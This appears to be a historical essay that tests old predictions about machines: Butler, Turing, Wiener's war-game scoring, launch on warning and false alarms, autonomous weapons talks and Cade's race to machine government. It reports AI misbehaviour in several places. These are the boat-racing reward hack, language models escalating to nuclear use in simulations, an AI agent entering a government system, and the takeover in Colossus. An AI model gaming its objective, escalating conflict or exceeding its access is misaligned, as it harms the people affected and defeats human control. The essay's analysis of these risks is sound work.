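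SF Encyclopedia's *Butler, Samuel* instead describes the ban as a harsh parody of Darwin's theory. Butler denied this in the letter and in the preface to the second edition. He later turned against Darwin's account of evolution, but in 1865 he had told Darwin that he "always delighted" in the *Origin*. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines, reports that commentators still disagree over whether Butler meant to support the theory or criticise it.

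Butler's letter is not neutral evidence, because he was writing to a man he admired and feared he had offended. His publications of July 1865 are better evidence, because he then had no offence to explain away, and in them he argued both sides. On 1 July a London paper, the *Reasoner*, printed an enlarged version of his 1863 argument. On 29 July the *Press* printed "Lucubratio Ebria", which he introduced as the product of a late glass of whisky. In it he called it "a mistake" to treat machines as living things that would triumph over mankind, and argued that they were extra limbs. He described an umbrella as an organ for keeping off rain, and a train as a foot that five hundred people could own at once.

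Both sides appear in *Erewhon* too, where the theory of limbs loses the debate. But Butler kept the theory. In his 1901 preface, he traced his later theory of life and habit back to it and called the later theory "quite sound". He said nothing similar about the war on the machines.

The 1863 letter is therefore best read as a satirical argument in the form of a forecast, and the novel is a scenario. Their claims can still be tested as written, but if one came true, it would be weak evidence of Butler's foresight, since he probably didn't believe it.

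### Readers who took the idea seriously

In a chapter of her last book, published in 1879, George Eliot imagined machines that could supply, repair and reproduce themselves. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, Butler thought she had taken the idea from *Erewhon*, though she knew enough of the science of the day to have reached it on her own.

The computing pioneer Alan Turing gave the argument a firmer basis in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for BBC radio. Butler's best examples of self-regulation were parts of steam engines, whereas Turing described a machine that would learn from experience, with a schoolmaster who pressed one key for pleasure and another for pain. Once machines could think, he said, they would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people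 should expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*.

No machine takes control in *Erewhon*. Turing cited the professor's fear but left out the ban and the war. He expected opposition from intellectuals worried about their jobs. In another broadcast that year he said that if machines ever overtook people, it would almost certainly be within a thousand years. Scholars disagree about how far he was joking, and in any case the thousand years will not be up for centuries.

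Frank Herbert took up the part Turing left out. The glossary of his novel *Dune* (1965), which Sci Phi Journal quotes, has an entry for the Butlerian Jihad, a 93-year crusade against "computers, thinking machines, and conscious robots". The crusade took place long before the story begins and left behind a commandment against making a machine "in the likeness of a human mind". Sci Phi Journal takes the name as an allusion to Samuel Butler. According to SlashFilm's *What Happened To The Thinking Machines In The Dune Universe*, the later, expanded series names the crusade after Manion Butler, a child whom a robot kills. Both explanations could be true, since the first concerns Herbert's source and the second concerns the history of his fictional world.

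### Where a ban draws its line

The professor in the novel admits that destroying every machine, as the 1863 letter demanded, would kill nearly everyone within six weeks, because people would lose their clothes, knives and food as well as their engines. Any ban that people could survive would have to spare some machines, and someone would have to decide which ones.

Herbert's commandment bans what people fear, a machine that thinks as they do. But somebody must judge whether a machine resembles a human mind, and people with money or power at stake will disagree. The Erewhonians used age, which is easier to check but only loosely related to danger. Their rule could ban a harmless mangle for being too new and allow an old design that might lead to something dangerous.

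Modern AI laws often use computing power to set thresholds. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token, or word fragment, of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 16 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10^11 × 1.6 × 10^13, or 9.6 × 10^24 operations, which is just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it needs 1.02 × 10^25 and exceeds the threshold, though a user probably couldn't tell the two models apart.

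Computing power is a better guide to danger than age, because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, but it is still an indirect measure. Engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable each year. A lower threshold catches more dangerous models but also more harmless ones. How many mistakes of each kind to accept is a political choice, and governments have chosen differently. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its main reporting threshold at 10^26, ten times Europe's.

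The European line is also much less strict than the Erewhonian one. A company whose model crosses it must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents, but it may still build and sell the model. The company can argue that its model should not count, and the European Commission can add models from below the line or move the line. Those corrections matter because new models keep appearing, whereas the Erewhonians had outlawed invention and could leave their figure unchanged.

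### The verdicts

Butler's prediction that people would depend more and more on machines has come true. The world had well under two billion people in 1863 and has more than eight billion now, and it could not feed them without engines, pumps and factory-made fertiliser. The prediction was a safe one, because the trend was already plain in the age of steam. His prediction that ever more people would be bound to tend the machines has proved less accurate. Automation has eliminated many of those jobs, including the job of shovelling coal into the engines Butler had in mind.

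Butler's claim that machines will hold supremacy is untestable because he set no deadline in 1863, and the characters in *Erewhon* talk of ten thousand years or a hundred thousand. Machines now outdo people at many kinds of mental work, but people still own them and run the world's governments. If the letter is read as a warning, people did not escape machine rule by heeding it, because they went on building machines.

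Butler's prediction that machines would treat people kindly once they ruled can't be tested yet, because machines do not rule. He expected kindness because the machines would need human help, but he allowed that they might eventually learn to reproduce without it, so his reason may no longer hold by the time they rule. His comparison with horses is also less comforting than he made it sound, because people kept far fewer horses once engines could do their work.

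The ban and the civil war cannot be tested either, because they belong to the past of an imaginary country and Butler never claimed that a real one would follow it. The closest real case he could have known was that of the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816 because they feared for their wages and jobs. Parliament sided with the owners and made breaking the machines punishable by death.

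## Wiener and the critics of the 1980s on war by machine error

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought people had dismissed Samuel Butler too easily. He wrote that the machines of Butler's day supplied only power, but that by 1960 they also did some thinking and communicating. He added a more specific fear to Butler's, that a computer could bring on a ruinous war while working exactly as designed. Two decades later, after false alarms in the American missile warning system, a number of computer scientists raised the more ordinary fear that the computer would go wrong.

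### A war game with the wrong score

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) used a checkers program as his main example. The simplest game-playing program gives a fixed number of points to each feature of a position, such as pieces won or lost, and picks the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews its past games and adjusts the points to fit the games it won. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, a checkers program could beat its programmer. He concluded that such machines were no longer completely under their makers' control.

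He then applied this to nuclear war, writing that it was "quite in the cards" that learning machines would program the pushing of the button. The machines could not learn from real nuclear wars, because enough wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. Weapons would also change too quickly for old experience to be useful. The machines would have to learn from war games, and somebody would have to write the rules for winning. If those rules left out something the country cared about, a machine might find a policy that won "a nominal victory on points" but destroyed the country.

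For example, suppose a war game awards 10 points for each enemy base destroyed and deducts 5 for each base lost. In a surprise attack, the program destroys 80 enemy bases and loses 40, scoring 800 − 200 = 600. Keeping the peace scores 0. The enemy's reply also destroys 50 cities, but cities don't affect the score, so the program attacks. If the designers then deduct 10 points per city, the attack still scores 100. Peace scores higher only if the penalty is above 12 points per city, and nobody can find the right penalty by trial and error in a real war.

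Wiener also worried that machines would act too fast for people to respond. He gave the example of a driver who sees a wall too late and hits it even though the brakes work. He also compared the operators of a fast machine to patients with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because they can't sense their body's position. People might be able to switch the machine off and still not learn in time that they should. He therefore thought that human understanding of such machines had to keep pace with their performance.

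Wiener's remark about the button is a scenario, since "in the cards" means only that something may well happen. His remark about the scoring rules is a conditional forecast. He was also careful about dates, and declined to predict when chess programs would reach master level, though friends of his expected it in 10 to 25 years. His friends were right, because the chess computer Belle earned the title of master in the United States in 1983.

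### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, in a passage quoted on Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, only what people put into it comes out. Any "intentions" it seems to have, in his view, are the programmer's own or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer specified.

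Samuel was right that the programmer supplies the goal, but Wiener's argument doesn't depend on the machine having a will. In the invented war game, the attack on the enemy's bases is a subsidiary intention in Samuel's sense. The machine derives it from what the programmers specified, using their rules, but they would be horrified by it.

Samuel's own program fit his case awkwardly. *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, in American Scientist, reports that the program began beating him quite early on. Samuel had written the rules for learning, but not the particular choices that defeated him. The program was not ideal evidence for Wiener either, because the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* notes that it never performed as well as advertised.

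Later experiments have supported Wiener's point about scoring rules. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to score more by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same few targets repeatedly, while its boat caught fire and never finished the race. This is the same failure as in the invented war game, though nobody was harmed and the researchers had plenty of time to notice.

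*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), a study of simulated crises by Rivera and colleagues, came closer to Wiener's subject. In it, language models played the leaders of eight imaginary countries. All five models tested escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases some used nuclear weapons. The models were early ones, and nobody had trained them to win the game, so the study supports the general worry about machines and war more than the specific mechanism Wiener described.

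In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) still called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Looking back in 1981, he wrote in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that his fears had proved "largely unjustified". Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past panics over technology, likewise says that Wiener's prophecies did not come true. That is a fair objection to Wiener's gloomier remarks about machines in general, but it doesn't settle the claim about war, because no country is known to have let a learning machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

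### The argument over launch on warning

By the 1980s the dispute had moved to launch on warning, the policy of firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. The alternative is to "ride out" the attack and retaliate once it has certainly happened. Borning (1987) explained in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* why launch on warning tempted military planners. Missiles had become accurate enough to destroy other missiles in their underground silos, so a country that waited might lose its land-based missiles. If it fired at once, the attacker's warheads would hit empty silos.

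Firing at once left little time to assess a warning. A missile took about 30 minutes to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States, and American radars could detect it about halfway through its flight. American Pershing II missiles in Europe could reach their Soviet targets in 12 minutes or less. Computers had to process the warning data, because people could not do it quickly enough.

Officials would not say plainly whether launch on warning was American policy. A general from Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, told Congress that the country had the option and had to keep it, because an enemy could never be sure it would not be used. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, went further and testified that American forces were "operationally geared for launch on warning".

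Opponents were already writing about the policy in 1981. Phillips argued in *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War* that it could only make an accidental nuclear war more likely. In October 1981, computer scientists at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto and at Stanford University started an electronic discussion group. It became Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) in 1982, according to Stanford University Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007*.

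CPSR backed a lawsuit by Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford, to stop the government from firing missiles as soon as computers determined that an attack was under way. He argued that this policy violated Congress's authority to declare war. A district judge dismissed the case as a political question. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985), an appeals court upheld the dismissal in November 1985 for a different reason. It found no evidence that the government had officially adopted the policy, and federal courts cannot give advisory opinions. The judges therefore never ruled on whether the computers were reliable enough.

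Three CPSR members, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, made the technical case in an assessment that Computers and People (1985) reprinted. They were responding to the Strategic Computing Initiative, a programme to build military AI, in whose plan the Pentagon promised machines that could adapt to unexpected enemy behaviour. They argued that any computer system, with or without AI, can respond appropriately only to a limited range of situations.

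Paul Edwards, then a graduate student, made a similar argument in *The Nation* in February 1985. *A Warning From the Past About the Dangers of AI* (Kreitner, 2025) quotes his claim that the Pentagon's research agency was placing part of the nuclear trigger "in the ghostly hands of a machine". Edwards predicted that computers would "always be untrustworthy nuclear guardians", because the people who program them can never anticipate every situation. If he was right, launch on warning is unsafe however good the computers become, because it depends on them to recognise an attack.

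Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who worked with CPSR, was more cautious. He argued that there was considerable doubt the systems could ever be reliable enough, but did not claim to prove they would fail. He predicted that increasingly accurate missiles would keep up the pressure to adopt launch on warning, and that a country that adopted it would almost certainly activate it only in a crisis. He considered that the worst possible time to depend on an untested system.

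The physicist Richard Garwin took the other side. He proposed a system that would launch about 50 missiles unarmed and arm them in flight by a coded command. He calculated that even if random noise produced 1,000 false codes a minute, the risk of an accidental firing would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. Borning accepted the arithmetic but thought it misleading, because it covered only the risk from random codes. Garwin's system would rely on one kind of sensor instead of two, and the Soviet Union might see 50 missiles approaching and fire back without knowing they were unarmed.

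### The false alarms

The critics could cite real failures. The three best known from the period had different causes, but people caught the error each time.

| Date | What failed | Who caught it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A test tape of a simulated attack ran on an American computer that somebody had mistakenly connected to the live warning system. | Duty officers, who found no attack in the data from the sensors themselves. The alert lasted six minutes. |
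| 3 and 6 June 1980 | A chip failed in an American communications computer. | Duty officers at three command posts, whose screens disagreed with one another. They cancelled the first alert after 3 minutes and 12 seconds. |
| 26 September 1983 | Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for missile launches. | Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, who reported a false alarm. |

Borning describes how the 1980 failure happened. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which ran the warning system, constantly sent filler messages to the other command posts to test the lines. These had the same form as attack warnings, with a zero in the space for the number of missiles. When the chip failed, random digits replaced the zeros. The messages carried none of the standard checks that would have exposed the error.

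Crews of about 100 bombers went to their planes and started the engines, and a command aircraft took off in Hawaii. The officers doubted the warning because NORAD's own sensors showed nothing and the numbers on the screens followed no logical pattern. They left the equipment as it was, hoping the fault would recur so they could find its cause. It recurred three days later, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

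People at the time disagreed about how close these errors came to causing a war. Schaefer, in *‘Launch On Warning’*, wrote that they had come dangerously close to setting off a chain of events leading to war. Borning, who agreed with her about launch on warning, thought the United States had been nowhere near launching its missiles. Officers had time to use their judgement, and the procedures required confirmation from a second, independent set of sensors. His assessment fits the details better. It is also a good argument against launch on warning, which would leave less time for both safeguards.

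An earlier alarm shows why better engineering is not a complete answer. On 5 October 1960, a new radar in Greenland picked up the rising moon, and the warning system reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty. No part had broken, but nobody had thought of the moon when deciding what the system should do. A mathematical proof that the program met its specification would not have helped, because the specification was wrong. Smith (1985) discussed such proofs in a paper for a Budapest symposium on unintentional nuclear war.

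Borning worried more about several things going wrong at once during a crisis than about a single computer or operator error, which he concluded was probably not the main danger. His example came from November 1956, when British and French forces were fighting in Egypt and Soviet troops were crushing a revolt in Hungary. In one night the American command in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down and a Soviet fleet on the move. Together these reports looked like the start of a war, but the jets were a flock of swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had broken down and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

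The Soviet alarm of 1983 was a partial test of this worry. It came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, at one of the tensest moments of the Cold War. The satellites indicated five launches. Petrov dismissed the alarm as false because he reasoned that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, and because he didn't trust the new system. This is only one case, and a different officer might have decided otherwise.

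### Perimeter and later nuclear command

The Soviet Union was meanwhile building Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand", which was closer to what Edwards feared. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from former Soviet officers and the people who interviewed them, such as David Hoffman in *The Dead Hand* (2009). By their account, it works in stages. The leadership switches it on during a crisis. Sensors then check for the light, shock and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and the system tests whether it can still communicate with the military command. If it detects explosions and cannot reach the command, launch authority passes to a few officers in a deep bunker. They can then launch rockets that fly over the surviving missiles and transmit firing orders to them.

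Perimeter entered service in 1985. According to Hoffman, its designers considered but rejected a version without the officers. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said the system was still on duty, but outsiders cannot check how much of it is automatic today.

One argument for Perimeter is that it helps avoid launch on warning, because leaders who know that retaliation will follow even if they die have less reason to fire on an uncertain alarm. But this works only if the sensors never mistake something else for a nuclear attack, and nobody can test them in a real one.

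Launch on warning has lasted well beyond the Cold War. The United States has kept the option. Russia's published nuclear policy lists reliable data about an incoming ballistic missile attack among the conditions for using nuclear weapons, and the American defence department reports that China is moving towards a similar posture.

In 2018 Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* RAND had held several workshops with specialists in nuclear weapons, AI and government to discuss how AI might change nuclear stability by 2040. They disagreed widely. Some doubted that AI would be capable enough to matter, some thought it should never have a part in nuclear decisions, and others worried most that an enemy would trick it.

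Geist and Lohn concluded that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never came close to controlling the weapons. If a country believed that AI could find its hidden missile launchers, it might feel pressure to launch its missiles before losing them, even if the belief was false. They also thought that AI might reduce the danger by giving leaders better information. Workshops like theirs are good for finding such scenarios but cannot measure how likely each one is, and Geist and Lohn did not claim otherwise.

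Some engineers want a much stricter rule. The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* argues that nuclear command systems should exclude AI, because nobody can adequately assure that it will work safely, and use as little other software as possible. It adds that the American military probably won't accept this, given its preference for complexity.

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi of China affirmed a more modest principle, that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made similar commitments in 2022. The statement with China is not a treaty, has no means of verification, and covers only the final decision. A person was in control in every false alarm in the table, and the danger was that the person would believe the computer.

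### Warwick and autonomous weapons

Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, extended the argument from nuclear missiles to weapons in general. In *March of the Machines* (1997) he predicted that arms races would create growing pressure to give robotic weapons more autonomy, which would be hard to resist. He also thought it almost inevitable that machines would eventually take over from people.

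Reviewers concentrated on the takeover. John Durant wrote in the *New Statesman* that computers were expressions of human power, not threats to it. He also objected to Warwick's suggestion that the chess computer Deep Blue had deliberately let Garry Kasparov win a match. Two Russian physiologists, V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva, argued that if some machines rebelled, people could use other machines to fight them. None of these objections applies to the claim about arms races, which assumes only that armies compete, not that machines have plans of their own.

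An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Its operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A remotely piloted drone need not be autonomous, and an autonomous weapon need not use AI. Armies are adding autonomous functions to more of their weapons, but public information does not always show how much a person was involved in a given attack. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* names Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East as places where weapons with some autonomy have caused concern.

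Diplomats have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so one country can block a new rule. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

The treaty's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without agreement on binding rules. About 100 countries wanted such rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. InfoCom's Greek report *ΟΗΕ* (2026) cites diplomats who said some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russian objections over procedure. The members agreed to spend two years drawing up an "instrument", as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports, but left open whether it would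 be binding.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a significant achievement, while the Red Cross said that states had missed an opportunity. Both descriptions are reasonable. The talks had never before produced a decision to draw up any agreement, but 163 states had supported a call in the UN General Assembly the month before to negotiate one. Some observers now want willing countries to write a treaty outside the convention, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. Such a treaty could pass without the consent of the main military powers, but it would not bind them unless they joined.

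In 2026 a company's AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, entered an Australian government system, and states responded diplomatically. This is mildly reassuring about machine errors in general, but it is weak evidence about nuclear warning, because governments have time to find out who was responsible for a computer intrusion but have only minutes after a missile warning.

### A war that did not happen

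None of the false alarms led to war, but this is weaker evidence against the critics than it looks. Suppose there were four serious false alarms during the Cold War. If each had a one-in-four chance of starting a nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war all four times would be 0.75⁴, or about 32%. If each had a one-in-100 chance, it would be about 96%. Someone who began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely should now favour the lower risk by about three to one.

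The calculation also depends on how many alarms there were, and governments have kept some of them secret. Borning wrote in 1987 that he could not find out whether the Soviet warning system had ever failed. Petrov's alarm had happened more than three years earlier but did not become public until the 1990s. The Pentagon said it would not have disclosed the American failures if hints of them had not leaked to the press.

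Hidden alarms could make the record either more or less reassuring. If there were 20 serious ones, a one-in-four risk of disaster each time is almost impossible to believe, because the chance of surviving them all would be about 0.3%. But even if the risk was only one in 100 each time, the combined risk from 20 alarms would have been about 18%, compared with 4% for four. Also, most of the alarms we know about came when no major crisis was under way, whereas the critics mainly feared an alarm during one.

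### The verdicts

Wiener suggested that learning machines would program the pushing of the button. As far as anyone knows, this has not happened, but he set no deadline, so the prediction cannot be tested. He also forecast that a machine with badly chosen rules for victory would probably produce a disastrous policy, which cannot be judged yet. Experiments with games have shown that the mechanism is real, and most of the other early predictions lack such evidence. Elon Musk returned to the idea in 2017, when he suggested that an AI might start a war because it judged a first strike the most likely way to win.

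Samuel claimed that nothing comes out of a machine unless someone put it in. The more reasonable reading is that machines will not pursue aims their programmers didn't intend, and this turned out to be wrong. If "put in" instead includes everything that follows from a program's instructions, however surprising, the claim is true of every program and no event could count against it.

Edwards's prediction that computers will always be untrustworthy nuclear guardians cannot be tested, because there is no safe way to show that a warning system is trustworthy in a nuclear crisis. The claim by CPSR's allies that launch on warning makes accidental war more likely also cannot be tested by its outcome, although the reasoning behind it is strong. Governments kept the option of launching on warning, so nobody can say that they averted the danger by listening to the critics.

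Borning's prediction that pressure to launch on warning would continue has come true. He also predicted that if the arms race continued unabated, there would be more computer-controlled weapons with little or no possibility of human intervention. This has partly come true. The nuclear arms race did abate, with the world's stockpiles falling from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but these computer-controlled weapons have spread anyway, mostly as conventional arms.

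Warwick correctly predicted that pressure for autonomy in weapons would grow and would be hard to resist. His prediction that machines will take over is untestable because he set no deadline. If the Geneva talks produce a binding treaty in 2028, his forecast that the pressure would be hard to resist may need to be reassessed, but only if the United States, Russia and Israel accept the treaty.

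## Cade and the Fifth Generation authors on national supremacy through machines

In 1966 the British scientist C. Maxwell Cade expected thinking machines to work so well that every major power would hand its government over to one, because it feared a rival that had already done so. The critics of the 1980s feared instead that a computer would start a nuclear war by mistake. In 1982 Japan began a national project to build intelligent computers, and the American and European responses gave the first chance to check part of Cade's reasoning.

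### Cade's argument

The passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes from Cade goes through six steps.

1. Political leaders slowly realise that people can build machines with "superhuman thinking ability".
2. Building one takes a major national effort.
3. A nation that has paid for such a machine will use it as fully as it can, so the machine will make major decisions of national policy.
4. The nation cannot keep control by withholding information. If the machine lacks data it will decide badly, and if it has all the data it will in effect run the country.
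5. Any major nation under "a superior, unemotional intelligence" will quickly rise to world domination. Other nations must install "mechanical ministers" of their own or submit.
6. The process ends with a single authority, a dictatorship "of an unparalleled type", over the whole Earth.

Cade thought the prize in step 5 guaranteed that somebody would build the machine, so one country could not prevent it by refusing. If Western countries held back, he wrote, it would be built where people were "more accustomed to iron dictatorships".

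An example with invented scores illustrates his reasoning. Two rival countries each score 3 if both keep people in charge and 2 if both hand control to machines. If only one hands over control, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. Each country therefore scores higher by handing over control, whether its rival keeps people in charge (4 instead of 3) or not (2 instead of 1). Both end up with 2, although they could have had 3.

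The result depends on how badly a country does if people stay in charge. If a government that used machines only as advisers could still score 2.5 against a rival that had handed control to machines, it would have no reason to do the same, since that would lower its score to 2. Cade ruled this out in step 4 by treating unrestricted advice as control. He was partly right, because officials who can't check a machine's reasoning may approve whatever it recommends. But they could still reject a recommendation, divide the work among several machines or stop using one that performed badly.

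Step 6 doesn't follow from step 5. If every major nation installed its own machine, the likely result would be several competing machine governments. Cade expected nations that saw a rival about to gain world domination to copy it or submit to it, and he didn't mention war in this passage. The bargaining account suggests that he should have, because a nation facing such a large and fast shift in power may attack while it still can.

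D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus*, from the same year, shows one way several machines could become a single authority. The American government gives a computer sole control of its nuclear missiles, reasoning that a machine won't panic or lose its temper. The Soviet Union turns out to have built a similar computer. The two machines demand a permanent link, fire missiles when their governments cut it, and then combine to rule the world. The superpowers never go to war with each other. Jones's governments have a more ordinary motive than Cade's. They want a reliable defence and do not expect the machine to run the country.

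### What Japan set out to build

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982. Earlier generations of computers had used vacuum tubes, transistors and then increasingly dense chips. The fifth would differ in function by reasoning from stored knowledge.

The planners adopted the view of Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford University, that intelligent behaviour depends more on specific knowledge than on reasoning power. His "expert systems" stored the rules of thumb of a human specialist, such as a doctor, and applied them to new cases. The Japanese wanted machines that could do this far faster and with far more knowledge.

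The Fifth Generation designers measured speed in logical inferences per second, where an inference is one step of reasoning. Given the facts that Ann is Bob's mother and Bob is Carl's father, and a rule that a parent's mother is a grandmother, a program can infer that Ann is Carl's grandmother. According to Lehmann-Haupt (1983), who reviewed a book about the project for the *New York Times*, computers of the day performed 10,000 to 100,000 inferences a second and the new ones would perform 100 million to 1 billion. Ordinary computers worked one step at a time, so the designers planned to have many processors reason at once. The machines were also supposed to understand speech and pictures and to translate between languages.

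A new research centre in Tokyo, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), ran the project with researchers on loan from eight electronics companies. The science writer Pamela McCorduck visited in 1982. In *This Could Be Important* (2019), she recalls that NEC was determined to make the project succeed, but Hitachi told her that MITI "made them do it". The whole project struck her as terribly fragile.

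Two accounts of what Japan wanted from the project conflict, though neither mentions a military aim. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, maintain that the government was paying for basic research to benefit the international community and never aimed to improve Japan's competitiveness. But Creative Computing (1984) quotes a Japanese statement from the time that the work would provide the country "with bargaining power" and fulfill its duty as an economic power. The earlier statement is better evidence of the motives, because its author did not yet know that the project would fail commercially.

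### What Feigenbaum and McCorduck predicted

In 1983 Feigenbaum and McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, the book Lehmann-Haupt reviewed. They predicted that machines which process knowledge would become "an engine for the new wealth of nations", as important as land, labour and capital had been. They thought Japan could build such machines and, even if it fell short of its full design, would probably achieve enough to make competing pointless for any other nation. The United States, they wrote, would become "the first great post-industrial agrarian society".

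*The Fifth Generation* called for the American government to respond with a national centre that would gather all knowledge and distribute it by computer. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), criticised the book in *The New York Review of Books* that October. By his account, it also called for an American project on the scale of the Moon landings and warned that the alternative was "the wimpish end" of the American century.

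*The Fifth Generation* has a six-page chapter on defence. Feigenbaum and McCorduck noted that Israel had recently shot down 79 Syrian aircraft without losing any of its own, and they credited this largely to skilled human management of the electronic battle. In future, they wrote, such management "can and will be done by computer". They predicted that the smart weapons of the 1990s would make those of 1982 look like wind-up toys. They thought the United States could not let such technology slip away to Japan, which they described as casual about technological secrets.

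Feigenbaum and McCorduck forecast that economic power would pass to Japan and that the United States would lose a military advantage along with it. They did not predict a war with Japan, but some of their language was warlike. In a passage that *What is DARPA's Strategic Computing Program?* (2019) quotes, they wrote that losing the American computer industry would be "a mortal economic wound", and that superior technology usually wins a war, whether "martial, entrepreneurial, or cultural".

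Weizenbaum thought the authors had considered only two possibilities, winning and losing. He noted that Feigenbaum had co-founded two companies that sold AI software. The authors quoted a Pentagon official who offered to pay for an American project if somebody could think of a good defence application, then promised "other compelling reasons" for the project. Weizenbaum found no reasons except defence in the remaining forty pages. He also compared the book's tone to Nazi propaganda, which didn't help his better arguments.

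He predicted that Japan would build "some remarkable hardware" within ten years but nothing radically ahead of American designs. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, reached a similar view in *Reason* magazine. McCarthy (1984) had no doubt that the Japanese would build their parallel machines, but he doubted that they would make them intelligent, because that required scientific discoveries, which cannot be scheduled. When he visited ICOT, he learned that none of its roughly 40 researchers was working on common sense. He also disliked the talk of a battle to the death that only one country's computer industry could survive.

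### The programmes that followed

In 1981 Britain sent a delegation to the Tokyo conference where Japan presented its plans. The next year a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom recommended a national programme. The United States and the European Community soon had programmes too.

| Programme | Money | Aims |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan, from 1982 | ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, by 1992 | Parallel computers that reason from stored knowledge |
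| Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), United States, from 1982 | Tens of millions of dollars a year from member companies | Shared research on chips, software and AI |
| Alvey programme, Britain, from 1983 | £350 million over five years, £200 million of it from the government | Chips, software engineering, knowledge-based systems and easier ways to use computers |
| Strategic Computing, United States, from 1983 | Just over $1 billion in ten years | Machine intelligence for the armed forces |
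| ESPRIT, European Community, from 1984 | 1.5 billion ecus for the first five years, half of it from industry | Joint research by companies in different European countries |

Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993) gives the Japanese figure and reports that the project employed around 100 young engineers. The figure averages about $38 million a year over eleven years, while Strategic Computing alone spent roughly $100 million a year. The Alvey programme and the first phase of ESPRIT also each cost more than the whole Japanese project at the exchange rates of the time. The comparison is rough because the other programmes covered more subjects, but the reaction to the Japanese project was much larger than the project itself.

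MCC was the most unusual American response because competing companies funded it jointly. They chose Bobby Inman, a retired admiral who had directed the National Security Agency, to run it from Austin, Texas. In 1984 Congress passed a law that reduced the risk of antitrust lawsuits against such ventures. IBM did not join MCC, but its research chief, Ralph Gomory, told McCorduck that the Japanese challenge was a life-and-death struggle.

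Strategic Computing was the only programme in the table with openly military aims. In October 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, issued *Strategic Computing*, a plan that promised a new generation of "machine intelligence technology" to solve critical problems in defence. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* lists three applications meant to appeal to the armed services: an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, battle management software for the Navy and robotic vehicles for the Army. The reporter Schwartz recorded that in 1984 Pentagon officials told Congress to expect future "wars by computer", which the side with better technology would win. They were raising the programme's yearly budget from $50 million to $95 million.

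Planning for DARPA's Strategic Computing program started before *The Fifth Generation* could have had much effect. Stanford's collection of Feigenbaum's papers includes a document called *DARPA Program in Strategic Computing and Survivability* (1983), which dates from April, about when the book came out. Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s* does describe the book as a must-read on Capitol Hill, and in June 1983 Feigenbaum told a House committee that the era of reasoning machines was inevitable.

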